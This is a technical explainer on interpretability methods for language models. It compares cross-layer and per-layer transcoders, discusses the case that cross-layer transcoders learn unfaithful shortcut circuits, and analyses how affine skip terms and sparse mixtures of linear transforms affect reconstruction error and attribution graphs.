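In a model with $L$ MLP layers, PLTs need $L$ decoder matrices and a CLT needs $L(L+1)/2$. Both need $L$ encoder matrices of the same size. With equal numbers of features, the CLT therefore has

$$\frac{L + L(L+1)/2}{2L} = \frac{L+3}{4}$$

times as many parameters as the PLTs.

| Model | MLP layers | Decoder matrices in a CLT | CLT parameters relative to PLTs |
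|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 78 | 3.75 times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 136 | 4.75 times |
| 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues | 17 | 153 | 5 times |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 666 | 9.75 times |

For Qwen3-8B-Base, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a CLT with 32,768 features per layer has about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model itself. PLTs with the same number of features would have under 10 billion, and a researcher could train them one layer at a time instead of training all layers together, as a CLT requires.

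Training a CLT on a small model still takes a manageable amount of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B would take 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. The second estimate also assumes three times as many training tokens. With *CLT-Forge*, training a CLT with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B took 17 hours on eight H100s. The model's activations for that run would have taken up about 20 terabytes uncompressed, but compression reduced this to about 4.

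Comparing a CLT with per-layer transcoders at an equal number of features is unfair because the CLT is much larger. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two at equal training compute, and report that CLTs did better on some metrics and about as well on others. A CLT needs far fewer features for the same performance, which offsets the extra compute each feature requires.

Lindsey and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs with the same number of parameters on GPT-2. The CLTs still generally had higher replacement scores at the same L0, at least up to a few hundred active features per token, though the researchers note that the PLTs were not dramatically worse. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. So the CLT's advantage doesn't come only from having more parameters, although it may be smaller than the gap between 0.61 and 0.37 suggests.

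The CLTs in *CLT-Forge* explain 70% to 80% of the variance and have higher replacement scores than the CLT on the 18-layer model. The best CLT of Zhuo and colleagues roughly matches the 18-layer model's score on a much deeper model. But neither paper includes PLTs, so these results don't help in choosing between the two types. On Qwen3-8B-Base, matching the CLT's parameter count would give PLTs about 320,000 features per layer, and their error could be considerably lower than that of PLTs with 32,768. Researchers have also looked for ways to get the benefits of a CLT with fewer resources, such as skip terms and incremental CLTs, which share decoders between features.

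### Copenhagen and Denmark

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the CLT collapses the PLT graph's long chain of Copenhagen features into layer 1. If the model repeats "Copenhagen" across layers only to keep it from fading, the CLT's version is a good summary. It is also more robust, because one missing feature in a PLT chain can stop a researcher from tracing the path further back.

But Ameisen and colleagues also found that some Copenhagen features in the PLT graph activate a Denmark feature. Copenhagen and Denmark features in successive layers then keep strengthening each other. The CLT graph shows none of this.

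The loop can disappear from a CLT's graph. In an invented four-layer example, Copenhagen in layer 1 activates Denmark in layer 2, which activates Copenhagen again in layer 3, which activates Denmark more strongly in layer 4. A CLT can reproduce all of these outputs perfectly with one Copenhagen feature in layer 1 that writes "Denmark" to layers 2 and 4 and "Copenhagen" to layer 3. According to the PLT graph, suppressing Denmark in layer 2 would weaken everything after it. According to the CLT graph, the outputs of layers 3 and 4 would stay the same, because they depend only on layer 1.

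Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is unfaithful here only to the extent that the original model has the same loop. The PLT graph is evidence for the loop but not proof, since PLTs are approximations too.

### The argument that CLTs favour shortcuts

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that such cases are a predictable result of how CLTs are trained. Their argument has four steps:

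1. A wide, shallow network can often approximate a deep one.
2. A CLT contains a wide, shallow network, because its earliest features can write directly to every MLP output.
3. A shallow approximation normally needs many more units, which should count against it. But once an early feature is active, writing to more layers costs almost nothing, whereas an active feature in a later layer adds to the penalty.
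4. The training loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity. If a shortcut reconstructs the outputs equally well with fewer active features, it has the lower loss, whether or not the model computes its answer that way.

To test this, they built a small network by hand, so that they knew exactly how it worked. It has two MLP layers and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

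$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Every value has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. In the PLTs, the second layer's features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT had no active features in the second layer. Its first layer had eight working features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs whose answer is "true", and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output.

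In the real network, cutting the connection between the two layers destroys the answer. The CLT's graph shows no such dependence.

Counting active features shows why a sparsity penalty leads to this. The figures below are the lowest possible averages over the 16 inputs, assuming the transcoders reconstruct the raw outputs. Lange and colleagues standardised the outputs, so their trained CLT had a higher count of about two.

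| Solution | First layer | Second layer | Total L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the network's own neurons | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Sparsest PLTs | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Sparsest CLT | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Twelve of the 16 inputs produce a nonzero output in the first layer. Giving each of them its own feature lowers that layer's average to 0.75 active features per input. PLTs can therefore also gain from memorising inputs within a layer, but they still need features in the second layer. Only the CLT can leave the second layer empty, which removes the last 0.25.

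Per-layer transcoders can learn unfaithful solutions too. An article in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, illustrates this with a one-layer network that computes absolute values. The exact solution needs only two neurons for each number, but a transcoder can learn a different mechanism. For example, if one input with three nonzero numbers appears very often in the training data, a single feature that memorises it is sparser than three general ones. CLTs add the possibility of skipping whole layers.

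### How common the shortcuts are in real models

Lange and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using CLTs and PLTs with about 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, which they also trained on all layers at once, the number of active features was similar across layers.

They then measured which layers' features contributed to the top prediction of Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. The contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers with PLTs, but nearly all of them came from the first two layers with a CLT. This result is weaker than it looks, because a CLT graph assigns all of a feature's effects to the layer where it reads. A feature that reads in layer 1 and legitimately repeats "Copenhagen" until layer 20 would count entirely towards layer 1.

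Other CLTs don't have such a strong bias towards the first layers. The one that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base is most active in the middle layers, although they use Lange's argument to explain why its early layers have more active features than expected.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, 2026) trained CLTs on CLIP models, which process images as a grid of patches. For the patch positions, each layer's output came mostly from features in that same layer. Only the summary position, which collects information about the whole image, drew on features from many layers. Two of their three designs keep 128 features active in every layer, so the CLT would gain nothing by leaving later layers empty. This may partly explain why the patch positions relied on same-layer features, although they don't test it.

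The most detailed example from a language model uses the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the PLT graph, Lange and colleagues found one group of late features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The second group activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

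The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Its "sell" features connect mainly to features in the first two layers that respond to particular words or are active almost everywhere. Someone with only the CLT graph would conclude that the model had memorised the licence word for word, whereas someone with the PLT graph would conclude that it relies heavily on general grammar and that memorisation adds a correction.

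The tests on new prompts make the PLT version more believable, at least for the verb features. But nobody knows the true circuit, and Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right in this case. One example also can't show how often CLTs leave out such features.

### Replies and possible fixes

A wrong mechanism can lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the toy experiment didn't test, so the mechanism matters even to someone who cares only about predictions. For example, a lookup table could have a feature with the encoder vector (1, −1, 1, −1), a JumpReLU threshold of 3, and decoder vectors that write 1 at an activation of 4. On the input (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8), the real network gives $e = g = 0.6$ and $i = 0.2$, but the feature has an activation of 3.2 and writes 0.8 for all three. A PLT feature that copies the second-layer neuron would still give 0.2 if it received the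 real values of $e$ and $g$.

Lange and colleagues have a stricter view of faithfulness. Two programs can multiply numbers correctly on every input and still work differently, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. This difference may not matter for predicting a model's behaviour, but it is crucial for finding out whether the model carried out a particular step.

As a fix, Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the length of a feature's decoder vector in each layer and adding up the lengths, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers is about $N$ times as large. One researcher who had tried this with CLTs for Qwen 3 replied that it made little difference to how L0 varied across layers. This is probably because the penalty uses a tanh, which never exceeds 1. In the table at the start of this section, a feature that writes to four layers has a penalty of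 0.96, and adding up the lengths would raise it only to tanh(4), or about 1.00. Applying the tanh to each layer separately and then adding the results would give 3.05, the same as four separate features.

Another suggestion is to let features write only to the next few layers. With a window of five layers, an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, so training would take much less compute. The window would also prevent the longest shortcuts, but shortcuts within it would still be possible. Lange and colleagues haven't tested this.

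Fixing the number of active features in each layer might also help, because a CLT would no longer gain anything by leaving later layers empty. Per-layer TopK does this, but it lowers the replacement score by 0.04 on Qwen3-8B-Base. That drop could be acceptable if the higher score without it comes partly from shortcuts.

### When a PLT graph is the better guide

A CLT is usually better for finding which parts of a prompt led to a prediction. With a PLT replacement score of 0.37, nearly two thirds of the influence starts in error nodes, so many paths traced back from the prediction end before they reach the prompt. A CLT also makes sense for a first look at an unfamiliar behaviour, because its graph has fewer repeated nodes.

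PLTs are better for questions about intermediate steps, which a CLT can leave out. Examples are whether a model works out an intermediate result or recalls the answer directly, and in which layer one concept turns into another. The PLTs' low replacement score matters less for these questions because the researcher needs only a short stretch of the graph. Completeness is the more relevant score for a single node's direct inputs, and the PLTs scored 0.78, almost the same as the CLT.

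A CLT's training loss favours leaving out intermediate steps, so a step that does appear in the graph, such as the Texas features in the Dallas example, is fairly good evidence that the model performs it. A missing step is much weaker evidence that the model skips it, especially in a layer with few active CLT features.

Seven Copenhagen features in a PLT chain don't necessarily mean seven steps of reasoning, since the model may just be repeating the same information. A chain is more informative when the concept changes along the way, as it does from Copenhagen to Denmark.

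When the answer matters, making both PLT and CLT graphs for the same prompt is worthwhile. If an intermediate feature appears only in the PLT graph, the researcher can suppress it in the original model and check whether the later features weaken. If they don't, its omission from the CLT graph is probably correct.

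## Adding an affine skip term to lower reconstruction error

PLTs and CLTs predict an MLP's output from a few active features, even when a single matrix could compute much of that output. A skip transcoder includes such a matrix alongside the features. The matrix has no sparsity limit and doesn't count towards L0, so it can lower reconstruction error without adding feature nodes to the graph.

### The formula and what it costs

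Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, define the skip transcoder as

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the encoder and decoder of an ordinary per-layer transcoder. The affine skip term is $W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$.

At the start of training, $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ are zero and $b_2$ is the average MLP output, so the transcoder predicts the average on every token and has an FVU of 1. Every token then provides a training signal for $W_{\text{skip}}$, while a feature is trained only on the tokens where it is active, so training probably fits most of the linear part early.

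The skip matrix adds few parameters. If the residual stream has $d$ dimensions and the transcoder has $m$ features per dimension, the encoder and decoder together have $2md^2$ parameters and the skip matrix has $d^2$. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) trained skip transcoders with 32 features per dimension, so the skip matrix increased the parameter count by 1/64, or about 1.6%. On Llama 3.2 3B, that was about 10 million parameters on top of 604 million.

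A CLT can have skip terms too. In the CLTs of McDougall and colleagues, each skip matrix maps a layer's MLP input only to that layer's output, so the CLT needs only one skip matrix per layer. The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base has about 94 billion parameters, and 36 such matrices would add 0.6 billion.

### Why a few features can't imitate a dense map

As long as the same set $S$ of features stays active, a skip transcoder is an affine function of its input:

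$$f(x) = \Big(\sum_{i \in S} d_i e_i^\top + W_{\text{skip}}\Big)\,x + \text{constant}$$

Here $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature $i$. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Each product $d_i e_i^\top$ depends on the input only along $e_i$, and its output always lies along $d_i$, so its rank is 1. With $k$ active features, the sum has rank at most $k$.

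Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has a residual stream with 768 dimensions. With 32 active features and no skip, a small change to the input along any of at least 736 independent directions leaves the prediction exactly the same. Oldfield and colleagues make a similar point about the output, which $k$ active features confine to a $k$-dimensional subspace.

An MLP with ReLU neurons is also linear while the same neurons stay active. But it may have hundreds or thousands of active neurons, so its rank can be as high as 768. Many language models, including Pythia, use smoother activation functions, so their MLPs are only approximately linear near a given input. The same argument then applies to the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how small input changes affect the output.

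The skip term removes the rank limit, because $W_{\text{skip}}$ can have full rank. However, $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same on every token, while the MLP's Jacobian $J(x)$ changes with the input, so the features still have to supply the difference, $J(x) - W_{\text{skip}}$, with a matrix of rank $k$ or less. The skip therefore helps more when the Jacobians are similar across tokens.

Researchers can roughly estimate the possible benefit before training a transcoder by fitting an ordinary linear regression from MLP inputs to MLP outputs, which gives the lowest error any affine map can reach alone. If the regression explains 40% of the variance, the best skip transcoder has an FVU of at most 60%, even with no active features. The gain at a useful L0 would be smaller, because features would have explained some of that variance anyway.

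Rank isn't the only limit on how well a transcoder imitates an MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The transcoder had an average of 47 active features. If the MLP responded equally strongly in all 2,560 dimensions of its input, no matrix of rank 47 could score above

$$\sqrt{47/2560} \approx 0.14$$

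The measured value is higher, so the MLP's response must be concentrated in fewer directions. Nearly all of the match came from features that are near copies of single neurons. The remaining features scored only about 0.05, so a large part of the mismatch may come from features that don't follow the MLP's computation, and a skip term wouldn't correct those features.

### A two-dimensional example

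Suppose an MLP has two inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 + \max(x_1 - 1,\, 0)$$

Five ReLU neurons can compute this, two for each copied input and one for the last term. The function is linear except for the bend at $x_1 = 1$.

A skip transcoder needs only one feature to reproduce the function (x, y) → (x, y + max(0, x − 1)) exactly. The skip matrix copies the input, and the feature has encoder vector (1, 0), bias −1 and decoder vector (0, 1). For the input (3, 2), the skip gives (3, 2) and the feature adds (0, 2), for the correct output of (3, 4). For (0.5, 2), the feature is off and the skip alone gives the correct output of (0.5, 2).

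A plain transcoder with $k = 1$ has trouble even with the linear part. On each token, its output is a multiple of a single decoder vector, so it needs many features pointing in different directions just to copy the input. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions and $n$ features are evenly spaced around the circle, the share of the squared output that the transcoder misses is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)$$

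| Features in the plain transcoder | Share of the linear part missed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |

Each feature would be active on one slice of the plane. Someone reading the attribution graph might look for a concept for each slice, although the MLP treats all the slices alike. In two dimensions, 16 slices are enough for a good approximation, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a transcoder for a real language model couldn't cover the whole space this way. Real MLPs are also much less linear than this example, so a skip term helps them less.

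### What the skip achieved on Pythia-160M

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on the MLP layers of Pythia-160M. All three used TopK and were trained to match the MLP output, with mean squared error as the only loss. The training data was the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's own training corpus.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoders shows how much the remaining error worsens next-token prediction, measured by the rise in cross-entropy loss. At $k = 32$, the loss rose by 1.23% without the skip and by 0.73% with it, so the skip reduced the increase by about 40%.

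Adding the skip did not lower fuzzing or detection scores, and transcoder features scored higher than sparse autoencoder features with or without it. The skip also made up for plain transcoders sometimes reconstructing the output less accurately than sparse autoencoders. This gap is unsurprising, since a sparse autoencoder receives the same vector it has to reconstruct. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites these results as its reason for focusing on skip transcoders.

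For the larger models, the study's results table compares skip transcoders only with sparse autoencoders. Any advantage there could come from the skip connection, from predicting the output instead of reconstructing it, or from both. The study's direct evidence for the skip connection therefore comes from a single model with 160 million parameters.

Oldfield and colleagues later trained plain and skip transcoders on four models with up to 3 billion parameters. But they present the results only as curves, and they mainly wanted to compare both designs with a new one of their own.

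The unchanged interpretability scores cover only the features, because the skip matrix contributes on every token, so there is nothing to predict from a description. If the skip produced 30% of the output and the features stayed as readable as before, the scores would be the same, even though that 30% would no longer have a label.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose left interpreting the skip matrix to later work. They suggested using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks them by strength. They also expected skip transcoders to be well suited to circuit tracing, but hadn't tested this. Their loss measurements can't show whether they were right, because the loss depends only on the transcoder's total output. An attribution graph and its replacement score also depend on how that output is divided between the features and the skip.

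Lower reconstruction error doesn't always improve the model's predictions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a learned skip to a small set of MLP neurons, the FVU fell, but the predictions came no closer to the original model's.

### Why Gemma Scope 2 includes skip terms

McDougall and colleagues trained the transcoders and CLTs in Gemma Scope 2 both with and without skip terms. They credit the idea to Dunefsky and colleagues, although Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose present the skip transcoder as their own. Google DeepMind (2025) released the collection in December 2025 and describes skip transcoders and CLTs as tools for making multi-step computations easier to decipher.

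One reason for the skip term is that MLPs may be partly linear, in which case a matrix can model the linear part and the features can model the rest. The other reason is cross-layer superposition, where the features for one concept are spread over several layers. Plain PLTs need a separate feature in every layer that repeats "Copenhagen". With skip terms, the later layers could repeat it through their skip matrices and use features only for what is new. This would give PLTs some of a CLT's brevity with far fewer parameters.

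McDougall and colleagues argue that such a linear map is more faithful and gives cleaner attributions. This seems right if the MLP repeats the concept in every context, but less right if it does so only in some contexts.

In an invented example, a Copenhagen direction has strength 10 in the MLP's input on 100 tokens. The MLP adds another 5 in the same direction on 80 of them and nothing on the other 20. The best fixed multiplier for the skip is 0.4, so the skip adds 4 on all 100 tokens.

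| | Without the skip | With the skip |
|---|---|---|
| Error on each of the 80 tokens | 5 | 1 |
| Error on each of the 20 tokens | 0 | −4 |
| Total squared error | 2,000 | 400 |

The skip reduces the squared error by 80%. But on the 20 tokens, it adds a Copenhagen signal that the MLP doesn't produce, and a feature or an error node has to cancel it. So a skip can lower the average error and still give a worse account of some prompts.

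### The matched pairs in Gemma Scope 2

The skip terms lowered the FVU at a given L0 for both PLTs and CLTs. McDougall and colleagues plot this result but don't list the values.

They also made attribution graphs for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to complete an acronym, and counted how many feature nodes were needed to reach a given share of the total influence. CLTs needed fewer than PLTs, and both types needed fewer with a skip than without.

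This is weaker evidence than the FVU results. It comes from one prompt, and some of the reduction in nodes may be automatic, because influence passing through a skip matrix doesn't need a feature node. Fewer nodes could mean that the features explain the prediction more efficiently, or that they explain less of it.

The released transcoders would allow a much larger test. Every layer of Gemma 3 1B has PLTs in two sizes and with two L0 targets, which gives 104 pairs that differ only in the skip term. There are also four such pairs of CLTs. Comparisons should use the measured L0, since the quadratic penalty tends to overshoot its target.

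It is also important to check whether a transcoder has a skip, because the download page for one of the 4B models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, has both kinds in the same folders. If a program loaded a skip transcoder's features but left out its skip matrix, the matrix's entire contribution would end up in the error nodes.

### Replacing one dense map with many sparse ones

The Copenhagen example goes wrong because the skip is always on. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, use many linear maps and activate only a few on each token. A sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) predicts the MLP output as

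$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The vector $e_t$, the number $b_t$ and the activation function $\phi$ determine when transform $t$ is active and how strongly. The matrix $U_t V_t$ determines what the transform does to the input. A transform that is active only on the 80 tokens in the example could add the missing 5 on those tokens and nothing on the other 20.

Arithmetic provides part of the motivation for the skip term. Transcoders represent addition as a long list of special cases, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. There is evidence that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation could handle many sums at once. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues think transcoders might need an astronomical number of features to capture everything a model computes.

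Giving every transform a full matrix would take too many parameters, so $U_t$ and $V_t$ are narrow and their product has a limited rank. The best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a mix of ranks, with two transforms of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32 for every one of rank 512. The sparsity penalty multiplies each transform's activation by the overall size of its matrix, much as a CLT's penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors.

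On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs had much lower error than transcoders with the same L0 and number of parameters. Even the smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, the largest of which had about 10 million features. Judging by the mix of ranks, the smallest MOLTs had about 3,800 transforms. The researchers caution that poor tuning may have hurt the largest transcoders' performance.

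Comparing the two at equal L0 also favours MOLTs, because an active feature contributes a rank-1 matrix, while the average transform in this mix has a rank of about 83. Ten active transforms could therefore have a combined rank of more than 800, and a reader would have to understand ten complicated operations instead of ten directions.

On the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also substantially closer to the MLP's than the transcoders' were at the same L0. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues attribute this to L0 limiting the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian but not of a MOLT's. Larger transcoders matched the MLP's Jacobian less well than smaller ones, while the match for MOLTs was more stable across sizes.

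Oldfield and colleagues independently developed a similar method, the mixture of decoders. It has as many dense hidden units as the original MLP has neurons and combines them with tens of thousands of sparsely active experts, each with its own linear map. To save parameters, all the experts share one matrix and differ only in how they rescale its outputs, but each map can still have full rank.

In Oldfield and colleagues' experiments, this method preserved the model's predictions better than plain or skip transcoders at every sparsity level tested. At the lowest levels, its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than plain transcoders' error. Training also tended to produce one shared expert that performs a common transformation, and they compare the skip matrix to this expert. The better results suggest that a single fixed map misses a lot of what an MLP does. But the dense hidden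 units are a problem for attribution graphs, because a researcher would have to freeze thousands of them on each prompt to make the edges linear.

MOLTs are easier to include in a graph. Once a transform's activation is frozen, the transform is a fixed linear map, much like an attention head with a frozen attention pattern. It has no decoder vector, though, so it can't be a node the way a transcoder feature can. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features as nodes and label each edge with the transforms that carried the influence.

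The texts that activate a transform are about as easy to interpret as those for transcoder features. One transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. It is often less clear what the transforms do. In one graph, a "France" feature influenced a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, so the label on the edge added no information. Many other edges passed through transforms that respond to common words such as "is".

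The sparse autoencoders also have reconstruction errors, so imitating the MLP better wouldn't remove every error node. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues suggest breaking these errors into pairs of a feature and a transform from the previous layer, which would give some of them a readable source, but they haven't tried it. They describe their results as preliminary and the graphs as somewhat more unwieldy than those made with transcoders. Skip transcoders change the method much less, since the features remain the nodes and each layer gains only one linear path.

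## Tracing influence through an affine skip term

An affine skip term changes the weights of edges in an attribution graph, including those that start at error nodes, but has no node of its own. A skip transcoder can therefore reconstruct every layer more accurately than a transcoder without the skip term, and a larger share of the prediction can still trace back to error nodes.

### How the skip changes an edge

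Freezing attention and normalisation makes everything between one MLP and the next linear. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that replacing the MLPs with transcoders then makes the whole graph strictly linear, so the effect of one node on another needs no approximation. (They call transcoders "skip SAEs", but the name does not refer to affine skip terms.) Adding an affine skip term keeps the graph linear, because the gradient of $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ is $W_{\text{skip}}$ for every input.

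But the skip opens a new route. With a plain transcoder, gradients stop at each MLP output, so influence can cross a layer only along the residual stream or through attention. With a skip, influence can also pass through the linear part of the MLP. Let $H_j$ stand for the frozen attention in layer $j$, and $S_j$ for the skip matrix combined with the frozen normalisation. If an earlier node wrote the vector $v$ to the residual stream, its contribution after layer $j$ is

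$$(I + S_j)(I + H_j)\,v = v + H_j v + S_j v + S_j H_j v$$

The four terms are the residual path, the attention path, the skip path, and the path through attention and then the skip.

For two features at the same token position, leaving attention aside, the edge from feature $s$ in layer $\ell$ to feature $t$ in layer $m$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; e_t^\top (I + S_{m-1}) \cdots (I + S_{\ell+1})\, d_s$$

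where $d_s$ is the source's decoder vector and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. If the two layers are adjacent, no skip lies between them and the edge is the same as before. Every layer in between doubles the number of routes. An edge from GPT-2's first layer to its last crosses ten other layers, so it adds up 1,024 routes into one number.

For example, suppose a feature in layer 1 has activation 4 and decoder vector (1, 0), and a feature in layer 3 has encoder vector (0.5, 0.25). The skip matrix in layer 2 is

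$$S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table also includes an error node in layer 1.

| Source in layer 1 | Vector it writes | Residual path | Skip path | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | (4, 0) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Error node | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without the skip, the error vector is orthogonal to the encoder vector, so it has no effect on the target. The skip matrix changes the error vector's direction, and the error node then supplies a tenth of the target's input from these two sources.

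A skip can also erase whatever earlier nodes, including error nodes, wrote in a direction if its matrix multiplies that direction by −1. The paths within a single edge add up before the scoring code takes absolute values, so a residual path of +3 and a skip path of −2 count as 1.

Adding the skip doesn't change the number of nodes in the graph, and one backward pass per target still computes all the edges. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* predicts that a skip is unlikely to interfere with gradient-based circuit tracing. The prediction is correct for the calculation, but it doesn't imply that the resulting graph is easier to explain.

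### Less error in the layer, more error in the graph

In an invented example, a plain transcoder's features supply 0.7 of a layer's output, and the layer's own error node supplies the other 0.3. A tenth of the features' input comes from earlier error nodes. With a skip connection added, the features supply 0.4, the skip 0.5 and the layer's own error node only 0.1. But three fifths of the skip's input comes from earlier error nodes.

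| Part of the output | Without a skip | With a skip |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier error, through features | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Earlier error, through the skip | – | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| The layer's own error | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Total traced to error | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The layer's own error fell by two thirds, but the share of the output that traces back to error rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

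The skip's input could well contain more error than the features' input. Most of an error vector usually has no effect on a feature, which responds to only one direction, whereas a skip matrix can respond to every direction. Researchers also train transcoders on the original model's activations, which include everything the transcoders in earlier layers failed to reproduce. If that content helps to predict the MLP output, the transcoder will learn to use it.

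Lindsey and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why reconstruction error and replacement score can diverge. All of the skip's output counts toward a lower reconstruction error, but only the part that came from earlier features, not earlier errors, counts toward a higher replacement score.

### When a skip lowers the error-node share

The result depends on what the skip replaces. Suppose it takes over an amount $f$ that features used to supply and an amount $r$ that used to be the layer's own error. Let $\varepsilon_f$ be the share of error in the features' input and $\varepsilon_s$ the share in the skip's input. The skip lowers the total traced to error when

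$$\varepsilon_s < \frac{r + f\,\varepsilon_f}{r + f}$$

In the example above, $f$ is 0.3, $r$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon_f$ is 0.1, so the limit is 0.46. The skip's actual share was 0.6. If it had been 0.3, the total would have fallen to 0.29.

In the next table, the skip's error share is still 0.6, but the skip supplies only 0.3 of the output. Without a skip, the total is again 0.37.

| What the skip takes over | Highest error share at which it helps | Total traced to error |
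|---|---|---|
| 0.3 from the layer's own error | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 from each | 0.55 | 0.385 |
| 0.3 from features | 0.10 | 0.52 |

A skip that replaces only error can't make the attribution worse, because even a path that is mostly error is better than an error node. But when a skip replaces only features, it helps only if its input contains less error than the features' input. Training doesn't distinguish between the two cases, since the loss depends only on the total output and the number of active features.

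These calculations treat one layer at a time, so they miss an advantage the skip has across several layers. Suppose a concept passes through four features in a row, and each gets a tenth of its input from error nodes. About 0.66 of the influence remains after all four steps. If skips carried the concept past those layers directly, and a fifth of what they carried was error, 0.8 would remain.

Shorter walks can also lower the completeness score even when nothing has got worse. If the replacement score stays at 0.6 while the average walk shrinks from four steps to three, completeness drops from 0.90 to 0.87, because the same amount of error is divided among fewer steps. The replacement score is therefore safer for comparing transcoders with and without a skip.

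### What happened on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B

In a 2025 sweep on GPT-2 small, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than plain PLTs at the same L0, but no better replacement scores. Skip variants generally scored slightly lower than the same design without a skip, except when very few features were active. At equal reconstruction error, their replacement scores were clearly lower. The researchers suspect that skips carry errors forward from earlier layers and amplify their effect on later ones.

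The exception at very low L0 fits the inequality above. When only a few features are active, much of the MLP output is error, so the skip mostly replaces error. When more features are active, they already cover some of the linear part, and the skip increasingly replaces features. This is only a plausible reading, because nobody has measured $f$ and $r$ on GPT-2.

On Llama 3.2 1B, adding a skip again lowered both the reconstruction error at a given L0 and the replacement score at a given reconstruction error. But here reconstruction improved enough that skip PLTs did better overall than plain PLTs, though still worse than CLTs. This may be because Llama's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions and GPT-2's has 768, so the same number of active features covers a smaller fraction of Llama's stream and leaves more error for the skip to replace.

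The replacement score is too generous to skips in one respect, because it counts a path from an embedding through several skips to the logit as fully explained, although no feature lies on it. If skip matrices reproduced every MLP's output perfectly, the score would be 1.0 and the graph would contain only tokens and logits. Skip PLTs didn't beat plain ones on GPT-2 despite this advantage, which is a fairly strong negative result.

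The same group finetuned a skip PLT for GPT-2 so that the plain replacement model, with no errors added back, would predict the same next tokens as the original model. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The average FVU hardly changed, from 22.6% to 23%, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The researchers had hoped the score would rise, but KL divergence depends only on the final prediction, so training on it does not favour routes through labelled features over routes through the skip. They think that more weight on reconstruction, or a different form of end-to-end training, might work better.

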